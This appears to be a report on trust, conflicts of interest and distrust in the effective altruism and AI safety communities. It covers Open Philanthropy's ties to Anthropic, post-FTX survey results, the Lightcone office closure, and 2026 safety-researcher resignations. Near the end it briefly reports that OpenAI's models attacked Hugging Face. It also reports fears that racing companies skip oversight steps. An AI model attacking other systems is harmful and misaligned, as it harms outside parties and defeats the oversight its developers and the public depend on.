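Ties of money and friendship make it hard to tell whether an opinion is sincere. If a researcher whose grant comes from friends of Anthropic says that Anthropic is good for the world, they may believe it or may be afraid of losing the grant. A listener who can't tell which learns little from the remark. This is unfair to sincere researchers, who can't easily prove their sincerity.

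Some of these ties are very close. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked, it disclosed Karnofsky's household and family ties to the Amodeis. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher who lived with Karnofsky, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Readers of the disclosure could discount Open Philanthropy's opinion of OpenAI, but they couldn't tell from it by how much.

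According to Scripps News, Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and reached a value of $2 trillion on the first day, before settling at around $1.3 trillion. Months earlier, a commenter on Karnofsky's defence of the new scaling policy was astonished that people could write at such length without mentioning that he would become a billionaire by marriage. Karnofsky's arguments about a company pausing alone can be judged without considering his wealth, but his assurances about how Anthropic will behave depend much more on whether people trust him.

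Amodei says he isn't part of effective altruism, but The Standard reports that his personal and professional circle has close ties to it. Dickens alleges that Anthropic has lied about its connection to the movement. A person can have many friends and investors in a movement without belonging to it, so Amodei's statement may be true and still give outsiders a poor idea of how close he is to effective altruism.

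Tallinn has told people who ask why he invests in AI despite worrying about it that his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks critics wrongly assume that the technology wouldn't have arrived without his money, but he accepted that their criticism was fair as a question about what policy people like him should follow. He also corrected the common mistake that Bankman-Fried's firm took part in Anthropic's first round. It bought $500 million of non-voting shares later.

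Careers can bias people as well. In 2025 Dickens wrote that he found it hard to trust that AI safety people really cared about AI safety. He said many had worked at AI companies and stood to gain from faster progress, while others enjoyed machine learning and had conveniently concluded that doing more of it was the way to make AI safe. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, replied that many of his colleagues had entered the field because of arguments about extinction and gave up credit for work they thought mattered. He said he would be "completely shocked" if half of them weren't highly motivated by the risk, and thought people had better reason to doubt senior executives.

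One of Dickens's examples was Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath test, and some Epoch researchers had left to found an AI start-up. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, had written that he supported faster AI development, partly because his family and friends might benefit in time. Dickens had assumed Epoch existed to reduce the risk of extinction, but admitted the group had never said so. He praised its openness and guessed that for every group like it, three or more only pretended to care. A commenter objected that the behaviour Dickens described would look the same whether a quarter of people in AI safety acted that way or all of them did.

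Sevilla was open about his views, but Nanda and Habryka still came to different conclusions about his motives. Nanda noted that Sevilla put the chance of AI turning out badly for humanity at 15%, and thought he was sincerely motivated in part by that risk. Habryka read the same posts and concluded that the risk wasn't one of the main reasons for Sevilla's work.

### Dickens's case against Open Philanthropy

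In 2024 Dickens had written that people couldn't trust Open Philanthropy to do a good job on AI safety. He had regarded it as the gold standard of EA research until about a year before, and still thought it was probably good on other causes. He gave two main reasons:

1. It was reluctant to do anything to stop the AI companies, or to fund people who tried.
2. It had ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had money in the company, Open Philanthropy's staff might also profit from faster AI, and its leaders were friends with Anthropic's. Dickens agreed with the economist Bryan Caplan that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money.

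He then stayed off LessWrong for three days because he was afraid people would be angry. He had thought there was only about a 25% chance that the post would be valuable, but suspected that others agreed with the post and didn't dare to say so.

Habryka thought the problem was broader than Anthropic. In Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy avoided anyone who might embarrass Moskovitz, a large donor to the Democratic Party, and would fund bipartisan work but nothing even slightly right of centre. Habryka said that MIRI, CFAR, Lightcone and most of the people who had founded the field could no longer get its money. Habryka runs Lightcone and so had a stake in who got funded. Habryka also warned that the comment was partly speculation about motives that people had reason to hide.

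Several replies challenged parts of this account. One commenter pointed to the Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy funds and which places people in the offices of both parties. Another said that many of the field's founders didn't need grants because they now worked for AI companies or governments. The same commenter thought giving up some safety grants in return for political influence was sensible, since most useful technical research was happening inside the companies. Others disagreed, saying that a funder could choose to build up research outside the companies instead.

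A commenter who shared some of Dickens's disappointment offered perhaps the best defence of Open Philanthropy's good faith. Its staff may think that AI could go many ways and that Anthropic might solve alignment, so they would have little reason to attack the company. In policy work, they had to choose between people who understood AI but not government and people for whom the reverse was true. The commenter thought they had often chosen badly and had blocked some people from explaining the danger plainly to officials, but also credited them with building the field and starting important careers.

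The conflict of interest remains, but these replies show that someone without shares or friends at Anthropic could have made the same grants. The grants by themselves are therefore weak evidence of bad motives. Better evidence would be a case in which Open Philanthropy's staff turned down a project they judged worthwhile in order to protect Anthropic, but Dickens didn't give one.

The critics' record as forecasters is mixed too. Habryka once gave a 20–25% chance to a theory of coordinated scheming around the attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI, and later agreed it was mostly wrong. But Habryka gave only a 50% chance that Open Philanthropy would stop funding SPARC, a summer programme for gifted students, and the funding did stop. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, thought the uncertainty was harmful whoever was right, because people put effort into wondering how suspicious to be, and the few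 who raise concerns get worn out by resistance.

### The 2024 withdrawal and who pays now

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation called Good Ventures. In 2024 it withdrew from several areas, including work on whether AI systems might be sentient and some support for the rationalist community. Moskovitz said the reasons went beyond "PR risk" and included the limits of his own attention and energy.

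Habryka objected to the phrase "withdrawing from cause areas" because a funder that withdraws from an area would still pay for a group's other work. He said multiple Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed that the policy worked more like a blacklist. A group that did any substantial work in a forbidden area could lose all its funding, with occasional exceptions. If that's right, grantees have to guess which work might disqualify them, and will probably avoid more topics than the donor intended. The donor is entitled to choose what to fund, but it could have published the rule.

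In 2024 Habryka estimated Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at around $50 million a year and the whole field at around $400 million. He described the AI companies as the other main source of jobs and money. Alternative funders include the Long-Term Future Fund, the grantmaking site Manifund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn largely finances. When Dickens looked for grantmakers' financial ties to AI companies, he found some at Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund but none at the Long-Term Future Fund.

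METR and the Alignment Research Center, another safety nonprofit, mostly declined Open Philanthropy's money to protect their independence. According to Habryka, they therefore took a large share of other donors' money, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Anthropic's staff may soon outspend every other funder of AI safety. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the company's co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, 1% of Anthropic's shares would be worth $13 billion, more than thirty times Habryka's estimate of what the whole field spent in a year. Some of the donated money would presumably go to AI safety, including to people whose job is to judge whether Anthropic is safe.

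## What surveys and testimony show about levels of trust

Dickens and Habryka have explained at length why they distrust a major funder, but their accounts don't show how many people share that distrust. Rethink Priorities has tried to measure trust with surveys. It began asking about trust because of a financial scandal that had little to do with AI, so the results are limited evidence about disputes over AI strategy.

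### FTX and the first survey

EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. He was "once the face of EA", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

The FTX scandal could damage trust in both the judgement and the integrity of EA leaders. Leaders who took the money without noticing the fraud had shown poor judgement, while any who had heard warnings and kept quiet to protect the donations would have shown a lack of integrity, which is worse. The first survey closed before allegations emerged that EA leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried's behaviour.

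That survey ran in December 2022. Rethink Priorities added questions about FTX to its regular EA Survey and gave a separate link to people who had already finished it. *FTX community response survey results* reports that 1,312 people answered. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) collaborated on the questions, although it was one of the organisations that respondents were asked to judge.

Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10, and then recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The average had fallen by 0.54 points since then, and the median from 8 to 7. The researchers called the drop significant but small. A commenter on the EA Forum thought it was big, because averages on such scales are nearly always between about 7 and 9.5. Individual scores in EA surveys typically differ from the average by about 1.7 points, so the drop was roughly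 a third of the normal spread.

The survey also asked whether the crisis had given people concerns about four aspects of EA. Of those who answered, 58% had concerns about the organisations that serve the whole movement, such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, 55% about the community and its norms, and 48% about the leaders of those organisations. Only 25% had concerns about EA's principles or philosophy, while 66% said they had no such concerns.

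"Concerns" is a mild word, though, and large majorities still tended to trust each of the three organisations. On a stricter question, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in EA public figures or leaders, excluding employees of FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda. The question didn't distinguish between doubts about the leaders' competence and doubts about their honesty.

Opinion was more divided about what to do. Of the respondents, 47% thought the community had responded well so far and 21% disagreed, while 39% wanted it to look very different afterwards and 42% did not. The most engaged members worried more than others about the organisations and their leaders but less about the principles, perhaps because they knew more about how the organisations worked.

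### A year later, and the 2024 survey

Rethink Priorities asked again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, this time with only 398 respondents. Satisfaction had slipped further.

| Survey | Average satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all respondents, before and after the collapse | 7.16 |
| End of 2022, after the collapse | 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
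| 2024, opened in December | 7.11 |

The fall from 6.99 to 6.77 could have come from different people answering. To check, the researchers compared the answers of people they could identify in both surveys and found that their satisfaction had fallen by 0.41 points. But this group was small, so the true fall could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 0.86 points.

They also asked everyone to remember how satisfied they had been shortly after the collapse. Respondents whose earlier answers could be matched had given an average of 7.4 at the time but now remembered 6.9. Perhaps they remembered it as worse than it was, or they may have been thinking of some weeks later, when more of the story was known and satisfaction was near its lowest. Either way, people can misremember their own satisfaction by half a point within a year. The drop reported in the first survey was about that size and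 also relied partly on memory. Better evidence that the drop was real comes from the main 2022 survey, which opened before FTX failed. Its scores fell as the weeks went by, at every level of engagement.

In the follow-up survey, 46% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that they would like the community to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26% disagreed. For the statement "EA currently has a vacuum of leadership", 41% agreed and 22% disagreed, but the most common single response was to neither agree nor disagree.

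One of the researchers put little weight on the leadership result, because the wording was somewhat leading and dissatisfied people are more likely to agree with a complaint. Some people who see a leadership vacuum may also not mind it. AFP reports that EA has no leader or spokesperson, and that Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the charity platform Giving What We Can, thinks this is good. CEA, however, announced in *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, that it would move from mainly providing infrastructure and support to taking more responsibility for the movement's direction.

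Most respondents still trusted CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours somewhat or a great deal. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy was slightly lower than a year earlier. The estimate for 80,000 Hours also fell, but by so little that trust may not have changed. Trust in CEA was well below trust in the other two, and 0.88 standard deviations below trust in 80,000 Hours. If trust follows a bell curve, about 81% of respondents trusted 80,000 Hours more than the typical respondent trusted CEA.

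The most recent EA Survey that Moss, who leads this research, has reported on opened in December 2024. Average satisfaction with the community was 7.11, and about 47% of respondents gave a score of 8 or more, compared with under 40% a year before. When asked how comfortable they were telling others about their involvement in EA, 53% chose an answer above the midpoint, and 70% did so when asked about bringing a friend to EA spaces. The published results on community satisfaction don't cover trust in leaders or organisations, so the newest figures on trust are now about three years old.

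Some of the rise from 6.77 to 7.11 may come from a return to a broader sample. Rethink Priorities recruited respondents to the smaller survey partly through an EA Forum post that also advertised a survey about harassment, and it expected such a post to attract people who were less happy than average. Respondents who came through the email list were more satisfied. The safest comparison is between the full surveys of 2020 and 2024, which shows a decline of 0.15 points.

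### How much of this is about AI

In the 2023–24 survey, 304 people wrote down reasons for being dissatisfied, whether or not they were dissatisfied overall. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and recorded how important each person considered them. The reasons most often considered very important were the way EA sets priorities among causes (22%), leadership (20%), diversity and inclusion (19%), scandals (18%), and too much attention to AI, other threats to human survival and the far future (16%). Counting reasons of any importance, diversity and inclusion was the most common, at 38%.

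The complaints about AI and about priorities overlap heavily, so their percentages can't be added. About 49 people made the strong form of the AI complaint, that the movement cared too much about AI and similar risks. Someone who thinks Anthropic is endangering the world, or that protesters are ruining the cause, has a different complaint and may well want EA to do more about AI.

Within the scandals theme, FTX was a very important reason for 13% of those who gave any. Another 4%, or around a dozen people, mentioned OpenAI, whose board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman a few weeks before the survey opened. Of the reasons listed, this is the closest to a dispute over AI strategy, and the timing probably led more people to mention it. The questions about trust in particular organisations did not cover the AI companies or the groups that campaign against them.

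People who care most about AI are, on average, more satisfied with EA than others. After the FTX collapse, survey respondents who gave more priority to long-term risks, including AI, expressed fewer concerns and more trust in Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 survey as a whole, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.25 with preferring such causes to present-day ones. In 2024, satisfaction was again higher among people who gave more priority to AI risk. Answering style may explain part of this pattern, since someone in a bad mood may give low ratings to everything.

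A correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction, so many people who put AI first are unhappy too. But it suggests that much of the distrust in these surveys comes from members who never wanted the movement to focus on AI. Those members would have little reason to side with either Dickens or Open Philanthropy.

People outside the consensus on AI can feel distrusted as well. One EA Forum user, who disagrees with most of the community about slowing AI development, insisted that they were still an effective altruist "in the senses that matter". The user complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than other EA values did, and that disagreements about it often provoked a strong backlash. The complaint may be true, but the surveys don't cover it.

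### The people who didn't answer

People who have lost all trust in a movement are unlikely to spend twenty minutes on its questionnaire. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invites people who "broadly identify with effective altruism" or are at all engaged with its community. Someone who quit in disgust in 2023 fits neither description and would probably never see the link.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because angry people who haven't left may be more eager than satisfied people to answer questions about a scandal. Rethink Priorities mentions both possibilities but can't say which effect was stronger in 2022.

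If all 1,312 people who answered FTX questions answered the one about lost trust, about 407 of them had lost a substantial amount. Another 2,255 people took the main 2022 survey but answered none of the FTX questions, some because they finished before those questions were added and didn't return. The share of everyone surveyed who had lost substantial trust would be about 11% if none of these people had, and about 75% if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, and the true figure may well be near 31%, but the survey alone can't establish that. The calculation also excludes people who had already left the community.

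Departures can even make a community look healthier. Suppose 80 people in a group of 100 rate their satisfaction at 7 and the other 20 rate it at 3, for an average of 6.2. If 15 of the unhappy people leave, the average rises to about 6.8, though no one's rating has changed. Newcomers can have the same effect. In the 2024 survey, people who had joined that year averaged 7.55, while those who had joined before 2010 averaged 6.25.

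The respondents change a great deal between surveys. After a reader suspected that many left-wing members had quit, the researchers used accounts and email addresses to look for the 2022 respondents in the 2024 data. Roughly three-quarters were missing, though they might have left EA, skipped the survey or given a new address. People on the left were hardly more likely to be missing than centrists, so the researchers found no sign of the departures the reader suspected. But with so many respondents missing and total responses down by around 40%, the similar averages for 2022 and 2024 describe largely different groups of people.

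### What people did

Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems because a person who cancels a newsletter is counted even if they never answer a survey. In autumn 2023, an EA Forum user collected figures that EA organisations publish about themselves and found that they were much worse than the surveys had suggested.

The EA newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 to the start of November 2022, then lost an average of 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023. New pledges to give away a share of one's income fell by about 70% in 2023. Until December 2022, EA Funds, a set of pooled charitable funds, had more donors each month than in the same month a year earlier, for as far back as comparisons were possible. The number of donors rose by 6% from November to December 2022, compared with an average of 36% over the previous five years. By September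 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year before.

A member of the outreach team at 80,000 Hours replied that several of its measures had dipped in early 2023 but that its data showed a somewhat different trend overall. Many of the other measures had only returned to their 2021 or early 2022 levels, which looked to the team member like a return to normal growth. The forum user answered that normal had meant years of steady growth, which had abruptly stopped or reversed.

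The timing makes it hard to doubt that FTX was involved, but the records don't show that people left because they had lost trust. The newsletter might have shrunk because disappointed readers cancelled, or because there was less money to advertise it after Bankman-Fried's foundation closed. Pledges might have fallen in January 2023 because there was no pledge drive that year. Some donors may have been poorer after a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrencies. The forum user left the question of causes for later and listed data that would help answer it, such as whether the newsletter was losing old readers or failing to find new ones.

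In the 2023–24 survey, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% said they had become more engaged. Another question found that 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA at all. Only 4% had given up all work on EA projects, and 2.5% had stopped donating to them. Dropping the name was common even among satisfied members, so people probably often did this as a tactic during a period of bad publicity. The more drastic changes were concentrated among people who rated their satisfaction below the midpoint of the scale. People who had changed their behaviour also trusted the organisations less.

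CEA reported in February 2026 that the number of people engaging with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, well above its target of at most 10%, after two years of moderate decline. In November 2026 its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP, "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at a conference in New York. Robinson has an interest in reporting growth, since CEA exists partly to make the movement grow, but the turnaround in its numbers is large. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that trust has returned. Recent arrivals had no trust in the old leaders to lose, and many of them may have joined to work on AI.

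### An argument about integrity

Testimony from insiders can address what the surveys left out. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter was proud to belong to the AI safety community as long as it kept high standards of integrity and honour. Another replied that it didn't have much of either. Asked to compare it with nine other kinds of group, this critic guessed that the AI safety community was more likely to deliberately mislead the people it dealt with than political parties, churches, university departments or large bureaucracies were. The critic was warier only of AI companies and the US military, and added that the comparison with AI companies was complicated because around half of the AI safety community worked for them.

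The critic thought members of the AI safety community were more capable and determined than churchgoers, but not more wicked. In the critic's view, politicians and preachers may say false things out of habit without trying very hard to make any one person believe them, while people in AI safety deliberately plan how to change what others believe, and many of them think good results can justify doing so. The critic gave Bankman-Fried as an example and named several other prominent people without giving evidence against them.

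Someone with ten years in the community called this "a wild claim" and couldn't recall seeing anyone do it. This person worked for an organisation that explains the AI situation to the public and policymakers, and agreed that it planned its communications carefully, testing explanations on volunteers to see what confused them, but said it also tried to state its real beliefs, including its doubts. The critic accepted that this was different, and said that most people drop the effort to state their real beliefs.

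The critic then pointed to FTX and to Leverage Research, the psychology group from the same social scene. The defender replied that these were extreme cases and couldn't show that such planning was routine. The critic agreed that they didn't establish how typical it was, but thought the defender had avoided the worst people and was leaving the AI companies out of the definition of "community". A third commenter thought self-deception was the more common problem, because people who find a claim useful tend to stop questioning it. The critic granted that this happened a lot, but thought it was more common outside this community, and that deliberate planning distinguished the community from the rest of the world.

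Both of the main speakers may be reporting their experience accurately. They have dealt with different people, and neither kept a count of honest and dishonest dealings. The ranking is especially unreliable because the critic seems to know AI safety from the inside and most of the other groups from a distance. The claim that politicians plan so little rests partly on reading about their campaigns, and someone who had spent ten years inside a political party might have collected just as many stories of manipulation.

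To get from such stories to a rate of deception, someone would have to define who belongs to the community and what counts as deceiving people, then examine a fair sample of members and apply the same test to a comparison group, such as a church or a political party. Nobody in the discussion had done this. The critic still advised people to keep their guard up, describing the community as highly variable and warning against thinking of it as a "community of saints".

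## Effects on joint work and careers

Someone who loses trust in an ally may close a shared office, end a partnership or quit a job. People who do this usually explain why, and their explanations are most of the evidence on the harm distrust does in practice. They may also have ordinary reasons, such as money or tiredness, that they mention less.

### The Lightcone offices

In August 2021 Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and on effective altruist and rationalist projects. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used it at some point, and three organisations had their main office there. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. In January 2023, less than three months after FTX collapsed, Ben Pace of Lightcone told users that the office would close in March.

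*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reprints the messages in which Pace and Habryka gave their reasons for the closure. Habryka had thought the offices were worth running only if the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had begun to doubt this before FTX failed, and by the time he wrote, his trust had "greatly declined". He didn't see FTX as much of an exception to how the wider community treated honesty. He thought Anthropic's plan depended on trusting its leaders. He didn't accuse them of fraud, but he said he was only slightly better at judging their moral character than that of FTX's leaders.

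Some of his complaints dated from October 2022, before the collapse. He suspected that many people doing alignment research mainly wanted to make the field look respectable. Influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts without first arguing against them in public, including some that said OpenAI didn't take alignment seriously. He also blamed himself for giving in to social pressure to keep interesting but awkward people out of the offices. But he acknowledged that he might simply dislike seeing his community become more professional.

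Pace had practical reasons too. Running two sites took a lot of staff time, an office left little room for experiments, and the office had produced few new projects except among people who already knew each other. One user told Pace that it was often impossible to tell whether newcomers were curious about the research or trying to learn how to get rewarded.

Distrust was therefore a documented cause of the closure, though not the only one. About a hundred people with more or less permanent access lost a shared workplace, but nobody has shown that their research suffered. Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations and 13 other users, and thought they had enough time to make new plans. He also learned of benefits he hadn't known about before the interviews.

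Lightcone continued to run shared buildings but became more selective about whom it supported. When a commenter later asked why its Lighthaven venue was a good idea if the offices had been harmful, the team answered that Lighthaven mostly charges for its services, brings in more people from other communities, and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents.

Habryka still had doubts after the offices closed. In September 2023 he published *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad*, a dialogue with a friend who uses the name kave. He compared his position to working for a company with a gullible chief executive, since others could use whatever he built for purposes he thought harmful. In particular, he feared that LessWrong would become a "talent funnel" for AI companies. He needed people to work with but didn't know how to find them without being paranoid about much of the community.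 Kave was more hopeful. He argued that the community consists of what its members do, and that Habryka could improve it by building something good.

They also discussed the work of investigating bad behaviour. Habryka thought much of his influence might come from this work, but described himself as "continuously paying costs while alienating people". He worried that he might be recruited into a campaign against someone who had done nothing wrong. Kave suggested acting less forcefully when the evidence might be selective, and Habryka replied that moderate criticism mostly gets ignored. His worry about error was reasonable, since he added what he called minor retractions to critical claims about MacAskill in an EA Forum thread, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. He thought most of the retractions hardly affected his overall view.

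A dispute about someone's conduct can also reduce how much they benefit from their past work. Habryka observed that the community mostly rewards good work with standing, and he mentioned a researcher who had made useful contributions but could no longer benefit from them. The dialogue was informal, and he said he was blurting things out more than usual. It's good evidence of how much attention distrust took from one influential person, but his prediction about the talent funnel was only a fear.

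### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety parted far more quickly with Sherman, its director of public engagement, over his remark about burning down the labs. In its announcement, quoted in Transformer, the Center said the "connotation of statements like this" did not reflect its values.

The Center lost someone with decades of experience in television and video, and Sherman lost a job. Distrust between strategic camps may have had little to do with it, since almost any employer would worry about a spokesman who had talked that way, even if it agreed with everything else he said. The parting didn't end his career. He runs the AI Risk Network and GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the general public. He still describes AI safety as "islands" in need of an ocean to connect them, but the missed cooperation he is complaining about would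 be hard to measure.

### Whether to work at a frontier company

A safety researcher who joins a frontier company can study the strongest models and argue with the people who train them. The pay can also be very high. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) compares the salaries to those of professional athletes and notes that shares can make early employees billionaires. But former allies may then discount what the researcher says about the company, and a contract may limit what the researcher can say after leaving.

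Someone who refuses to work at an AI company keeps their independence, but has to find work in a much smaller nonprofit sector and may not see a dangerous model until the company releases it. Their standing may suffer too. Habryka thought that if the companies came to dominate alignment research, they might make it embarrassing to take part in LessWrong.

Either answer could therefore limit someone's later job options, but this is hard to document because employers seldom say why they reject an applicant. Publicly known job moves suggest that many options stay open, at least for researchers in high demand. Josh Engels, for example, worked on safety at Google DeepMind, turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and then joined METR, which evaluates such companies' models. Someone early in their career with only one offer might find the choice harder to reverse.

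People can also lose confidence in every strategy without suspecting anybody of bad faith. MIRI traditionally held that its own research was very hard but that everyone else's had no real chance of making AI safe. After a year as a full-time contractor for MIRI, one researcher agreed that its work was hard but was unsure whether the other approaches were hopeless, and set aside the time until the end of September to settle the question.

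It took two months longer than that and didn't produce an answer. The researcher got less and less done, avoided people out of embarrassment and began to dread sitting down to work. It helped to stop trying to choose the right strategy first and apply for whatever training was available. During a month on a machine learning course in London, the researcher explained half-formed ideas to new people and in doing so developed them into an experiment worth running. The researcher later led two small teams and took a job in AI security at a centre funded mostly by the US Defense Department.

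The researcher did lose months, but mainly blamed poor planning and a habit of avoiding unpleasant questions. Strategic disagreement probably contributed, because a newcomer who hears respected people call one another's work hopeless has to judge a dispute that the experts haven't settled. Distrust of people's motives doesn't seem to have played any part.

### The resignations of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on 8 September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake. He urged researchers at such companies to consider whether to stay quiet or demand different conditions. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our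 lives’* (2026) reports that the post drew more than 150 million views.

In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

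He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for the company's power. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too, so those shares don't suggest an obvious motive.

Nolan reported no official reply from Anthropic, but two of its senior researchers publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who said he was not speaking for Anthropic, wrote that its more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear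 of "less responsible" competitors.

Coxon's colleagues don't seem to have treated him as a traitor. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Another thought it was good that he had made the conversation public. A few messages can't show what most of the staff thought, and angry colleagues may have kept quiet. That week, Altman told a company-wide meeting at OpenAI that the company could slow its development, perhaps together with other laboratories, though some might not agree.

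Two safety researchers at Google DeepMind announced their departures within a week of Coxon. One of them, Engels, had already left three weeks before he posted about it on 12 September (DNA India, *‘AI can kill us all’*, 2026), though people sometimes describe both as following Coxon's example. Engels had enjoyed his work at DeepMind, but he moved to METR because he saw a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years (post quoted in The Indian Express, *‘We need more time’*, 2026) and wanted to study where misalignment comes from and whether existing precautions are good enough.

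Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation on 14 September. He thought researchers knew far too little about how to make AI systems' goals reliably match people's. He asked companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate with one another, and said his next job would be to help more people work on catastrophic risk. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* included no reply from Google, but Hassabis had already endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

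Mrinank Sharma's earlier resignation from Anthropic was more plainly about his employer's conduct. Sharma, who had led safeguards research, wrote on leaving in 2026 that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had also noticed the same failing in himself and in society generally. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure* compares his resignation to the earlier departures of safety researchers from OpenAI.

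Engels and Chughtai said they left mainly because of the danger of the technology, so their departures are weak evidence that distrust of colleagues drives people out. Coxon and Sharma had lost at least some confidence in how their companies would behave. The companies lost safety researchers, but it is unknown whether they then became more reckless, as Scott Alexander feared when he argued against mass resignations. Engels stayed in the field, moving from DeepMind to METR.

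### Conflict inside and between the companies

Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Altman supported, caused new arguments among the people who had to carry it out. El Cronista's *La iniciativa de seguridad de los líderes de IA provoca divisiones internas*, a Spanish version of a Financial Times report, describes how the announcements surprised employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. People close to the companies said hardly anything was ready. Many employees agreed that AI development should slow down but feared the effect on their own work.

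Outside evaluators were a particular source of conflict. Amodei had proposed giving them office passes, company laptops and access to internal tools. Some employees worried that this would put their most valuable technology at risk. OpenAI had been restricting access even for its own staff, partly to stop dishonest employees from tampering with its systems. It would naturally hesitate to admit outsiders, even those it considered honest. OpenAI said that it wanted to work with other laboratories but was more pragmatic than Anthropic. It also pointed out that it had paused some training, while Anthropic had not stopped its research.

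The rivalry is partly personal. Murgia, a Financial Times journalist, recalls in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that Altman and Amodei refused to hold hands in a group photograph with India's prime minister in February 2026. In September their companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, became involved in a dispute over credit for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A New York mathematician and a collaborator at Anthropic had been close to a solution when OpenAI completed one using about 10,000 AI agents, at a cost of millions of dollars. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, OpenAI started its attempt after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded.

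Two teams were therefore working separately on a problem they might have shared. But the companies could have raced for the prestige even if they had trusted each other completely, especially since both were preparing to go public. The duplicated effort resulted from competition, and it's hard to say how much distrust added to it.

Arguments inside the companies continued through the autumn. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it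 safe, and that Anthropic might hold back releases even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

### Rivals who still work together

Employees of rival companies have still acted together. On 28 July 2026, before Coxon resigned, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the number of signatories as 1,324. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

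OpenAI supported the idea as a company. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so alongside other laboratories. The letter shows that people on competing teams can agree on a public demand, but not that they trust one another. The signers gave up little, since they didn't promise to slow down, and people who suspect their rivals of cheating have the most to gain from tools for checking on them.

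Employees have also sided with a competitor against their own managers' interests. When the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI quickly signed its own military deal. But nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter declaring "We Will Not Be Divided" and urging their companies to resist the same pressure from the military, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

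Distrust of executives can also bring people together. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to nine people interviewed for an Irish Times article. Some researchers formed groups such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) had described elite researchers as the leaders of a revolt inside their companies.

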